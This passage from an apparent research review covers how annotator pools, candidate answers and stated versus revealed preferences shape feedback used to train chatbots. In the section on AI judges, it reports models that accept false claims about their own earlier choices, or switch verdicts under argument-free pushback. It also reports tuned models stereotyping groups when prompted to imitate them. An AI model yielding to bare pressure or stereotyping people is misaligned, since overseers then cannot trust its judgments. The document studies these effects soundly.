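The source of the ratings affected the models, at least in this experiment. In each comparison, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings improved more. Women rated responses as more toxic, and liberals and White participants rated them as less emotionally aware. It is therefore hard to know whether the models learned a group's particular idea of a good answer or just improved more because the ratings were harsher.

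The differences are also between pools drawn entirely from opposite sides of a divide, and real pools are usually less lopsided. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, which Ali and colleagues did not test, a 20-point error in the share of liberals would change emotional awareness by about one percentage point. Some of the measured difference may also come from which answers each group rated, because each person rated five and the two groups will often have rated different ones.

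The developer's technical decisions had larger effects in the same study. Direct preference optimization, which does not use a separate reward model, reduced toxicity about eight times as much as a rival algorithm. Ratings on a five-point scale led to a reduction about 22 percent larger than yes-or-no ratings did.

### When the candidate answers are too alike

Annotators can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that wrote *Diverging Preferences*) give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes two secular answers, a religious annotator's choice between them won't reveal that preference.

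To find out how often this happens, the researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and prepared answers that leaned toward different values. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. For each of 20 prompts, participants chose among four answers: one from each end of a dimension, a balanced one and a standard one from a Llama model.

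People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, which contained only 41 percent of the human scores. That figure is somewhat uncertain because each person's score rests on a limited number of choices, and a participant who clicked at random would average out near "balanced" and so count as someone the models fail to represent. The models' answers also look narrow without the human comparison. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way contained one that expressed traditional values, and 30 percent contained one that expressed survival values.

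The researchers then tested whether a model could learn anything about these values from such answers. They took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick the answer in each pair that was closer to a given value, such as traditional values. In effect, this simulates a pool in which every annotator wants the same thing. When the candidates were PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat their untuned versions little more often than chance. When a single model wrote the candidates after being told to produce four responses "that represent diverse values", the win rates rose to around 70 to 90 percent.

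The researchers used GPT-4o both to label the training data and to score the results, though it agreed with hand labels on only 86 percent of test pairs for one dimension and 78 percent for the other. But GPT-4o judged every version of the data, so its errors can't easily explain why only one version worked. A developer who hires a broader pool but shows it the same answers as before may therefore see little change in the model.

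Zhang and colleagues used the more varied sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people differ on the same prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to study individual tastes.

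### What different pools reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for the tastes recorded in seven existing datasets, without choosing in advance which ones to test. They trained a small neural network (a sparse autoencoder) to pick out recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, and a language model described each difference in words. They then estimated how much each difference raised or lowered an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. They left out math, coding and other questions with a correct answer. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points.

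| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes concrete steps over advice about mindset | +17 |
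| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Arena's voters vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content, while Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred the model to deflect unethical requests. Many developers mix the two datasets and so train on contradictory preferences. When Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples in the Arena data, the trained model's safety scores on a standard benchmark rose by 37 percent with no loss in general performance.

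The table doesn't show that the groups contain different kinds of people, because they were judging in different settings. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and mark which reply was worse, so they were looking for harm. An Arena voter who sees a refusal has just had a question turned down. The same person might vote differently in the two settings. The 34-point penalty for sustainability may also reflect irrelevant answers rather than indifference to the environment, since someone who asked about cheap hotels may not have wanted an answer about eco-friendly ones.

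Comparing PRISM with Community Alignment shows how much the candidate answers matter. Both projects asked annotators to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the topic at all, while those in Community Alignment differed in content, such as whether they raised social justice or the environment. Neither dataset shows what its annotators would have thought of the other's answers.

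The features also captured only about two thirds of what a trained reward model could predict about people's choices, and a feature that correlates with winning isn't necessarily the reason an answer won.

### Pool, pretraining or company policy?

An experiment to isolate the effect of the pool would change only the annotators and keep the starting model, prompts, candidate answers and instructions the same. Ali and colleagues came closest to doing this. Most other evidence comes from finished models, which could have picked up their leanings at any stage.

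By 2023, Santurkar and colleagues had found that models given no instruction to take a particular perspective match some groups' opinions better than others'. Occhipinti and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which such leanings arise. One stage is pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text before any annotator sees its answers. They compared 11 base models, which had only been pretrained, with versions of the same models that had also been trained to follow instructions. Each model rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on a five-point scale. The researchers compared the distribution of its ratings with that of each group of annotators, using a similarity score from 0 (the model's ratings all at one end of the scale and the group's all at the other) to 1 (identical distributions).

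The base models matched White annotators better than Black annotators by 0.089 on average, and the instruction-tuned models did so by 0.047. So on these tasks the gap existed before tuning. Its size is uncertain, because for most base models it shrank once the researchers accounted for the different numbers of annotators in each group.

The pattern for age was different, with base models generally closest to the oldest annotators and most tuned models closest to the youngest. This is evidence that something in tuning changes whose judgments a model resembles, but it doesn't show that the annotators are the cause. Although the pools that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2022 were young, Occhipinti and colleagues tested other companies' models, whose annotators are mostly unknown. Instruction tuning also includes a great deal of machine-written material.

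Lai and colleagues make a stronger claim for pretraining. They focused on cases where one of four small models from Meta and Alibaba chose a label that no human annotator had chosen. From these cases they built a numerical profile of each model, which they call a ghost annotator, and compared it with the profiles of real people. When they built the ghosts from three of their four datasets, all four models were least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, who were the largest group of annotators, with 169 people. They conclude that adding annotators from a group isn't enough to bring a model closer to it, and that the mismatch probably comes from the pretraining text.

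Neither conclusion follows easily. The 169 men labeled the comparison data, and the study doesn't show that any of the models learned from their labels, so their number isn't evidence of what a larger share of a training pool would do. All four models were also instruction-tuned, so there is no untuned model to compare them with. The difference is small too. About 22 percent of the men were in the quarter of annotators most similar to the model, compared with the 25 percent expected if group made no difference. With 169 people, chance alone commonly moves such a figure by about three points. When the researchers built the ghosts from the same dataset as the annotators, the least similar group varied from model to model.

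Pretraining text may still influence a model's values more than the annotator pool does. Xu and colleagues think it probably does, even though they argue for better annotator selection. They don't test this in their position paper, and nobody has yet varied both the pretraining text and the annotator pool in one experiment on a large commercial model.

Company policy is a third influence. According to Chalkidis, developers choose the objectives, and their guidelines and training sessions shape how annotators judge. Anthropic also generates training data from written principles, and OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-5 to follow its safety policies. A model that declines to give its opinion on abortion may be following a rule that its annotators would have voted against, as PRISM's participants tended to do. We can't tell from a finished model's political lean alone whether it came from the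 annotators, the internet or company policy.

### Can AI stand-ins widen the pool?

AI judges seem weakest at capturing opinions that differ from the average, which are what a wider annotator pool is supposed to add. Developers might hope to fill gaps in the pool with AI judges because people are expensive and hard to recruit evenly. A good judge can track the average opinion closely, as o3 did in *HumanAgencyBench*.

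For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. They found that language models, reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's tastes diverged, even though the answers were of similar overall quality. One would expect this of systems that learn a single standard of quality.

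Using several AI judges may not add much variety. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 replies formed two main clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models had average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers acknowledge that this exaggerates the contrast, because the random pairs answered different requests. These figures also concern what models write, and models that write similar answers may still judge answers differently, although the small models in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment did make similar judgments.

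Developers could also ask a model to imitate the annotators they lack. A developer with too few older women, for example, could prompt the model to answer as one. Occhipinti and colleagues gave 23 models profiles that stated one or two of an annotator's gender, age, race and education, and tested whether this brought the models' ratings closer to those of real people in that group.

Demographic profiles brought 10 of the 11 base models closer, on average, to the annotators they described. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind that developers would normally use as judges, profiles helped five, left two unchanged and made five worse. The effect on tuned models also varied by group. Profiles of White people and of men brought them slightly closer to the matching annotators, while profiles of women and of Black and Asian people moved them further away. Asking a tuned model to answer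 as a Black annotator reduced its similarity to Black annotators by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The profile of a Black woman caused the largest reduction, 0.087 on offensiveness.

The next table gives a likely reason. It compares how far each group's average rating is from the overall human average with how far the profile moved the tuned models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

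| Task | Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness | Asian annotators | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Politeness | Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness | Black annotators | +0.028 | +0.003 |

Women in this data found the comments no more offensive than the average annotator did, but models asked to answer as a woman rated the comments as more offensive. The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators and moved in the wrong direction for Asian annotators' politeness ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, in which the profile activates an expectation about a group that is only loosely related to how its members rate.

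Individual cases can look stranger than the averages. Four men and four women had rated the comment about laws on women's bodies, and the women's ratings spanned the whole scale. A tuned Llama model with a woman's profile instead predicted an almost unanimous group, giving an 84 percent probability to "not offensive at all" and nearly none to the top of the scale.

The better results for base models are only weak evidence that the profiles captured differences between groups. These models initially rated comments as too offensive, and the profiles mostly lowered their ratings, which brought them closer to nearly everyone's. Their politeness ratings started too low and improved because the profiles tended to raise them. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average.

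All of this evidence comes from English texts and open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the best current systems may do better. Within that range, however, larger models matched human ratings better overall but gained no more from the profiles than smaller ones did. Occhipinti and colleagues advise against using demographic prompts as a substitute for recruiting people from the groups concerned. A developer who wants to use such prompts would need labels from real members of each group to check the model's imitation, and could give those labels more weight instead of using the prompts.

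## Why do people reward answers that differ from what they say they want?

Someone might say they want brief, factual answers from a chatbot but give their highest scores to long ones that sound authoritative. What a person says they want is a stated preference, and what their scores or choices reward is a revealed preference. The difference between the two is the preference articulation gap, usually called the stated–revealed preference gap in research papers.

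A reward model learns only from revealed preferences. Developers learn about stated preferences in other ways, such as through a settings page where users describe the answers they would like. When the two conflict, a chatbot's training favors different answers from the ones its instructions call for.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for this gap in the PRISM data, which link each participant's survey answers to the scores they later gave AI responses. This is a working paper, and they added many of the analyses after writing their plan, so some of the results below still need confirmation on other data.

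### What do the scores reward?

Before their first conversation, PRISM participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the importance of seven qualities in an AI model's answers. The average ratings were 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for being factual and informative, 86.8 for good writing, 80.5 for safety, 76.0 for covering several viewpoints, 69.8 for creativity and 54.2 for reflecting the participant's own values. When people rate nearly everything as important, it is hard to tell which qualities they would give up to get others. The researchers therefore worked mainly with relative priorities, which measure how far each rating is above or below that person's own average.

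The 1,396 participants in the analysis held a median of six conversations each. At the start of a conversation, up to four models answered the same message and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100, which produced 29,347 scored answers. Chen and colleagues compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. This removes the effects of some participants scoring more strictly and some questions being easier to answer well. For example, if one participant scores four answers 90, 70, 60 and 40, and a stricter one scores them 60, 40, 30 and 10, the scores are identical when measured from each person's own average.

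The statistical model behind the comparison is

score = conversation's baseline + sum over features of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

A feature's weight is the number of points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in that feature when the other features stay the same. One standard deviation is roughly a typical difference between answers to the same prompt. The model effect accounts for some models' answers being more popular in general, and the position effect accounts for any advantage from an answer's place on the screen. The table shows eight of the twelve features.

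| Feature | How the researchers measured it | Survey quality it stands for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | none | 5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Lines with lists, headings or bold type | none | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of defects such as broken-off endings | Good writing | 1.58 |
| Viewpoint phrases | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | Several viewpoints | 0.65 |
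| Caution phrases | Phrases such as "be careful" | Safety | 0.05 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | Factual and informative | −0.51 |
| Refusal language | Phrases such as "as an AI" | none | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight of any feature, but no slider covered it. Caution phrases made almost no difference to the scores, although participants had rated safety at 80.5.

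These weights are small next to the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers to a prompt. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen together account for 19.5 percent of the variation in scores within conversations, and adding all twelve features raises this to only 25.6 percent. Other factors account for most of the variation, perhaps including whether the answer was right, which nobody checked.

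The weight on length comes from mostly short answers. The median had 57 words, PRISM capped the length, and 12.9 percent broke off in the middle of a sentence. Participants were often choosing between a very brief answer and a somewhat fuller one, so the result doesn't mean they would prefer 800 words to 400. Length still counted in an answer's favor later in each conversation, when participants compared two answers from the same model, but its weight was only 1.84.

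### Do stated priorities show up in the scores?

The weights above are averages over everyone. A gap between statement and score is a matter of individuals: a person who puts safety first should reward safe answers more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight vary with the person's priorities:

person's weight = average weight + extra weight × relative priority

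A positive extra weight means that people who care more about a quality also reward it more. The extra weight averaged 0.09 points across the seven qualities, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so on this measure people's priorities had no detectable effect on their scores.

But the text measures are crude. An answer full of names and dates has high informational density even if every date is wrong. After each conversation, participants also rated their top-scoring answer on qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness, and these ratings barely tracked the text measures meant to capture the same qualities. The association was 0.01 for both factuality and helpfulness and −0.01 for safety, where 0 means no association. Perceived factuality was more closely associated with length, at 0.09.

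A standard explanation in psychology is the lens model of judgment, which Chen and colleagues trace to Kenneth Hammond's 1955 work. People can't see a quality such as factuality directly, so they infer it from visible cues, much as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. In a chatbot's answer, the cues might be length, numbers, lists and tone. A cue can suggest several qualities, each of which can have many cues. So a person can sincerely try to reward factual answers while their scores vary with length.

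The researchers then measured each quality in two ways that come closer to what people perceive. One was a weighted mix of all twelve features, with the weights chosen to predict participants' own ratings of that quality. The other did not use the text, only the model's reputation, meaning how factual, safe or creative other participants had found its answers. To keep a person's own ratings from influencing the result, the researchers calculated both measures from one half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

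| Measure of the quality | Extra weight, tested alone | Extra weight, all three tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Single text feature | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Mix of twelve features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Model's reputation among other participants | 0.93 | 0.85 |

So people who prioritized a quality gave higher scores to models that others found strong on it. The difference between the first and last rows is statistically clear, but the middle row can't be reliably distinguished from either. All the effects are small. Even the largest is under one point on a 100-point scale for each step in a person's priorities.

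The seven reputations were almost interchangeable, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models, so a reputation for factuality might only reflect being a good model overall. To check, the researchers mismatched the pairs, for instance by testing whether people who prized one quality favored models known for another. The average extra weight fell to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs. Participants were therefore responding to something specific to each quality, even though general quality made up most of each reputation.

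### What requests for shorter answers reveal

Participants could write open feedback after each conversation. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests for shorter or longer answers in this feedback, and found that 7 percent of participants asked for a shorter answer at least once and 24 percent asked for a longer answer at least once.

These requests matched people's scores much better than the sliders did. The researchers took the share of a person's other conversations that included a request for a shorter answer and subtracted the share that included a request for a longer one. Going from 0 to 1 on this measure lowers the weight on length by 6.16 points, slightly more than the average weight of 5.56. By this estimate, someone who asked for brevity every time would be roughly indifferent to length. Hardly anyone did, and a more typical difference between participants lowers the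 weight by 0.78 points. The link also held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just explaining scores they had already given. People's relative priorities on the seven sliders added no detectable information about their weight on length.

The rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a person found in a sample of the feedback, and about a quarter of those they flagged were false alarms. They missed indirect requests, such as those for more examples or options. Requests in the same conversation as the scores also showed no detectable link with the weight on length, which is odd if a request expresses what the person wanted at that moment. One possible reason is that people ask for a shorter answer when everything they have seen was too long, but that is a guess.

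Participants also rated their reasons for choosing the top answer, such as its helpfulness. These ratings were closely associated with the scores they gave that answer (0.55), but had almost no association with its length after accounting for those scores (0.03). People seem to report the impression an answer made on them rather than the features that may have produced it.

### How well can anyone predict a person's choices?

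If a person's statements or past scores reveal something about them, they should help predict which answers that person will prefer next. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8 percent of pairs correctly. The table shows how much various additions changed this figure, in percentage points.

| Change to the prediction | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add the person's slider ratings for text features | −0.23 |
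| Add the person's slider ratings for model reputations | +0.02 |
| Add age, gender and other background, with experience of AI | −0.55 |
| Add the person's requests in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Replace the model with a more flexible one that still treats everyone alike | +1.11 |

Knowing a person's requests would correct about one mistake in 1,000 pairs, while a better general model would correct eleven. Adding information can lower accuracy because the prediction model learns chance patterns that don't hold for new people.

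People differ in how much they favor longer answers. Chen and colleagues estimate an average weight on length of 0.23 and a typical spread between people of 0.17, in units that adjust for how widely each person spreads their scores. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people favor shorter answers when everything else is equal. Six conversations per person are enough to show that people differ in general, but too few to measure any one person's preferences. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only about 0.02.

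In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers about their reading habits and tastes, then had each choose between two short literary texts 100 times. A small model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.8 percent accuracy, up from about 70 percent with 15 choices. The survey answers contained some relevant information, but using them did not reliably improve on predictions from a reader's choices alone.

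The texts partly explain why the survey answers helped so little. The readers rated the importance of rich characters, a gripping plot and a precisely described setting, but each text was 150 words long and usually a random excerpt from a longer work, so a reader who cared most about plot had little chance to show it. The researchers chose this length to study style and content, and set aside qualities that appear only in longer works.

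### Where does the gap come from?

One explanation is that people have poor insight into their own judgments. In a classic 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people explain their choices with plausible theories about what should have mattered. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts their best-known experiment, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences in the stockings instead. Likewise, an annotator who says "I chose it because it was factual" might have been swayed by the answer's length or confident tone without realizing it.

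There is good evidence that an answer's tone can affect how accurate people think it is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models of the time to answer either cautiously or assertively, without telling the crowdworkers who judged the answers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers marked more. The researchers' own checks may also be biased, since they knew what they were testing.

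Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. That doesn't prove people reward confidence itself, because better answers may deserve more confidence, or good answers may strike people as more assertive. In a separate set of answers, Hosking and colleagues found that a refusal lowered overall scores much more than a factual error did. Errors are harder to notice than refusals, so annotators who care a great deal about accuracy may still fail to reward it.

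A less worrying explanation for the gap is that people describe their priorities accurately and score answers accordingly, but the researcher has measured the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues' results best support this explanation, because stated priorities began to predict scores once the researchers used other people's perceptions instead of counts of words and phrases. If people didn't know what they valued, a better measure shouldn't have helped.

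That comparison has its own weakness because a model's reputation averages many people's ratings. It therefore contains less random error than the text of a single answer, and might predict scores better for that reason alone, whether or not perception matters. Participants had also rated only the answer they scored highest in each conversation, so the reputations describe each model's winning answers. The mismatched pairs make general quality an unlikely explanation for the whole result, but the reputations still mostly measure general quality. Chen and colleagues leave these possibilities open.

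People's preferences also depend on context. The same person may want a short answer about a recipe and a long one about abortion, and a single slider setting can't express both. In PRISM, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those where participants could discuss anything, and it also rose with the length of the participant's message. The penalty for refusal language was smaller in the controversial conversations. Someone who says they generally prefer short answers may be right about most of their requests and still reward longer answers on controversial topics.

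People may also change their criteria while they grade. PRISM participants set the sliders before they had scored any answers, and someone who has never had a chatbot refuse a question may learn only during the conversations how much refusals annoy them. This could be one reason written requests fit the scores better than the sliders do, since people write the requests with real answers in front of them. Participants filled in the sliders only once, so the PRISM data can't confirm this. Repeating the survey after the last conversation would have shown whether their priorities had moved toward their scores.

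### Is length itself what people like?

In ordinary data, longer answers usually say more, so a preference for informative answers looks like a preference for long ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated the two by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, vagueness or flattery. For example, one rewrite padded a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise with extra words, and another added terms such as "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people compared the versions in each of 100 pairs.

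On average across the five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices. Reward models trained on other people's choices favored them, with a correlation of 0.36. Lists were the exception, because people favored them nearly as much as the reward models did. The difference most likely arises because features such as jargon appear alongside real merits in ordinary answers. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one answer had it, and a reward model can turn this slight preference into a strong one.

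Some of the gap between what people say they want and what a chatbot does may therefore arise after the annotators have finished. If people ask for clear answers and get jargon, their own ratings may not be the cause. However, the rewritten answers were artificial, and exaggerating one feature may have made it easier for annotators to notice and object to it.

### Do people remember what they chose?

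Annotators often write a short justification for each choice, which developers might hope will explain what the choice meant. Wu tested how closely such justifications follow the choice, using a method from a 2005 experiment. In that experiment, people looked at two photographs and picked the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. In 87 percent of cases, they didn't notice the swap at the time. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

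Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public dataset. After participants picked the answer they preferred, a new page sometimes displayed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify their choice. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants raised no objection in 91 percent of these 200 swaps.

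In one example, a participant read two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that discussed how the name became linked with the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and they praised it for "specific and accurate information".

That example is not typical. The table shows what participants wrote after the swaps.

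| Justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only about one in five justifications clearly defended the answer the participant had not chosen. More than a third still matched the original choice, so many participants seem to have remembered what they liked without noticing or mentioning that the text on the page was different. Some may have assumed they had clicked the wrong button, and others may have seen no benefit in complaining during a paid task. Including responses to the final questionnaire, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Language models sorted the justifications into these categories, and Wu reports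 checking the results by hand.

The experiment is stronger evidence about explanations than about labels. Wu swapped the answers after each participant had chosen, and a real annotation system would have recorded that choice correctly. Annotation platforms don't normally swap answers, and some keep both on the screen throughout. A person can miss a swap and still have had a good reason for the original choice. But a developer who collects written reasons can't assume that those reasons show what caused the choice, particularly when they're vague.

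### Do AI judges do better?

Wu also had fifteen language models each compare 200 pairs of answers, then calmly and falsely told them that they had chosen the other answer. When the models' earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent. When Wu had the models give only their choice, without reasoning, four accepted the claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, but six models still objected nearly every time.

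Open disagreement had a larger effect. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model changed its choice in 91.4 percent of cases. Changing one's mind after an objection isn't always a mistake, but this objection contained no argument. Developers can avoid this problem by not arguing with the judge. None of the fifteen models is among the current leaders, so the exact rates may not apply to the judges developers use now.

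### What would unreliable labels do to training?

In a third experiment, Wu reversed between 10 and 50 percent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained two small reward models on the result. The usual measure of a reward model, the share of test pairs it puts in the right order, fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30 percent. The gap between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank much faster. It halved with about 16 percent of the labels reversed for the smaller model and about 33 percent for the larger one.

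The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the two measures come apart. In the necklace example, 73 percent of people prefer the short answer, which gives it a lead of 1 in the reward model's scores. If random errors reverse 20 percent of the labels, the share of votes for the short answer becomes

0.73 × 0.80 + 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.638

The lead has shrunk by almost half, to about 0.57 (the natural logarithm of 0.638 / 0.362). The short answer still wins, so a test that checks only the order of the answers would not detect the change. With 50 percent of the labels reversed, the vote is evenly split and the labels contain no information about which answer people prefer.

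Reversing the labels of close pairs did far more harm than reversing those of clear ones. Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. When half the labels were reversed, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than random ones. Yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

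This doesn't follow from choice blindness, because the participants' failure to notice a swap didn't change their labels. The results show what would happen if a given share of labels were wrong, but the first experiment doesn't estimate that share. The reward models had only 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and the larger one tolerated more label errors. Wu notes that commercial reward models are typically even larger.

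### Should training follow the statement or the score?

One advantage of scores is that people don't need to explain themselves. Chung and colleagues asked readers for simple choices partly because non-experts may find it hard to put their criteria into words, and those choices predicted taste better than the survey did. Scores also involve trade-offs, because a person can put every slider near 100 but can't prefer both answers in a pair. If someone says they like brevity but keeps choosing fuller answers, they may have found the extra detail useful. A developer who shortened the answers anyway would be relying on what that person said before seeing any.

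What people say they want is a better guide than their scores when they lack facts that would change those scores. Suppose a user says that accuracy matters most, then gives a confident false answer 90 and a hesitant correct one 60. If they would reverse those scores on learning the facts, the scores were mistaken and the user does want accuracy. Training on those scores would teach the model to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues suggest training and paying a selected pool of annotators to reduce such errors. Fact-checking the answers before anyone scores them would address the cause more directly, but it costs more.

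A statement such as "I want factual answers" doesn't help a developer much, because almost everyone agrees with it and it doesn't specify what to change. A request such as "use fewer words" is easier to act on, and it was clearly linked to people's later scores in PRISM. Direct questions about length, lists and refusals are therefore a promising addition to broad sliders. Chen and colleagues recommend testing such questions against the same person's later choices. The gain of 0.13 percentage points is a reason for low expectations, although it comes from requests that participants happened to make and that imperfect rules detected. Asking everyone directly would at least give a developer an answer from each person.

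Developers can also correct the scores where they believe annotators reward the wrong thing. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which an answer with exaggerated padding, jargon or vagueness always lost. Averaged over the five features, this reduced how often the reward models disagreed with human majorities from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. For lists, however, disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, because people liked lists and the correction taught the models to avoid them.

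## Is there a settled preference behind each score?

Stated and revealed preferences can conflict only if a person has a preference. Someone asked to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" from 1 to 100 may not have one, but will still put the slider somewhere, and a reward model will learn from that number like any other. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether labels record preferences before debating how to combine them.

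### What else could a score record?

A score may be a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers were only weakly correlated. Later survey researchers found that adding a "don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

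A person may also form a preference during the task, from whatever stands out at that moment. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. People sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher number when they score the two separately. They also respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent mortality rate, though the facts are identical. A constructed preference is real when the person expresses it, but it may change with the wording or format. This could be one reason the graduate students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment gave matching verdicts in two formats only 60 percent of the time.

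Finally, annotators may have firm preferences but understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Their labels will conflict even if all three would agree about which answer is the most informative.

| Behind the label | Test | Telltale result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Show the same person the same item again after a delay | Scores vary widely, even where there is little to like or dislike |
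| Constructed preference | Change the wording or order but keep the content | Scores change with the wording or order |
| Different reading of the question | Interview annotators, or compare how groups answer several related questions | Each person is consistent, but people apply different criteria |

Asking raters to score the same item twice can't distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference, because scores may change in both cases. It also can't detect when a rater interprets the question differently, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass.

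### How often do people contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026), for people who had rated similar material twice. In *PluriHarms*, annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical prompts. Pairs had to reach 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in *PluriHarms*, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired scores.

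| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers. So in more than half of the pairs, the person scored two different answers and had good reason to score them differently.

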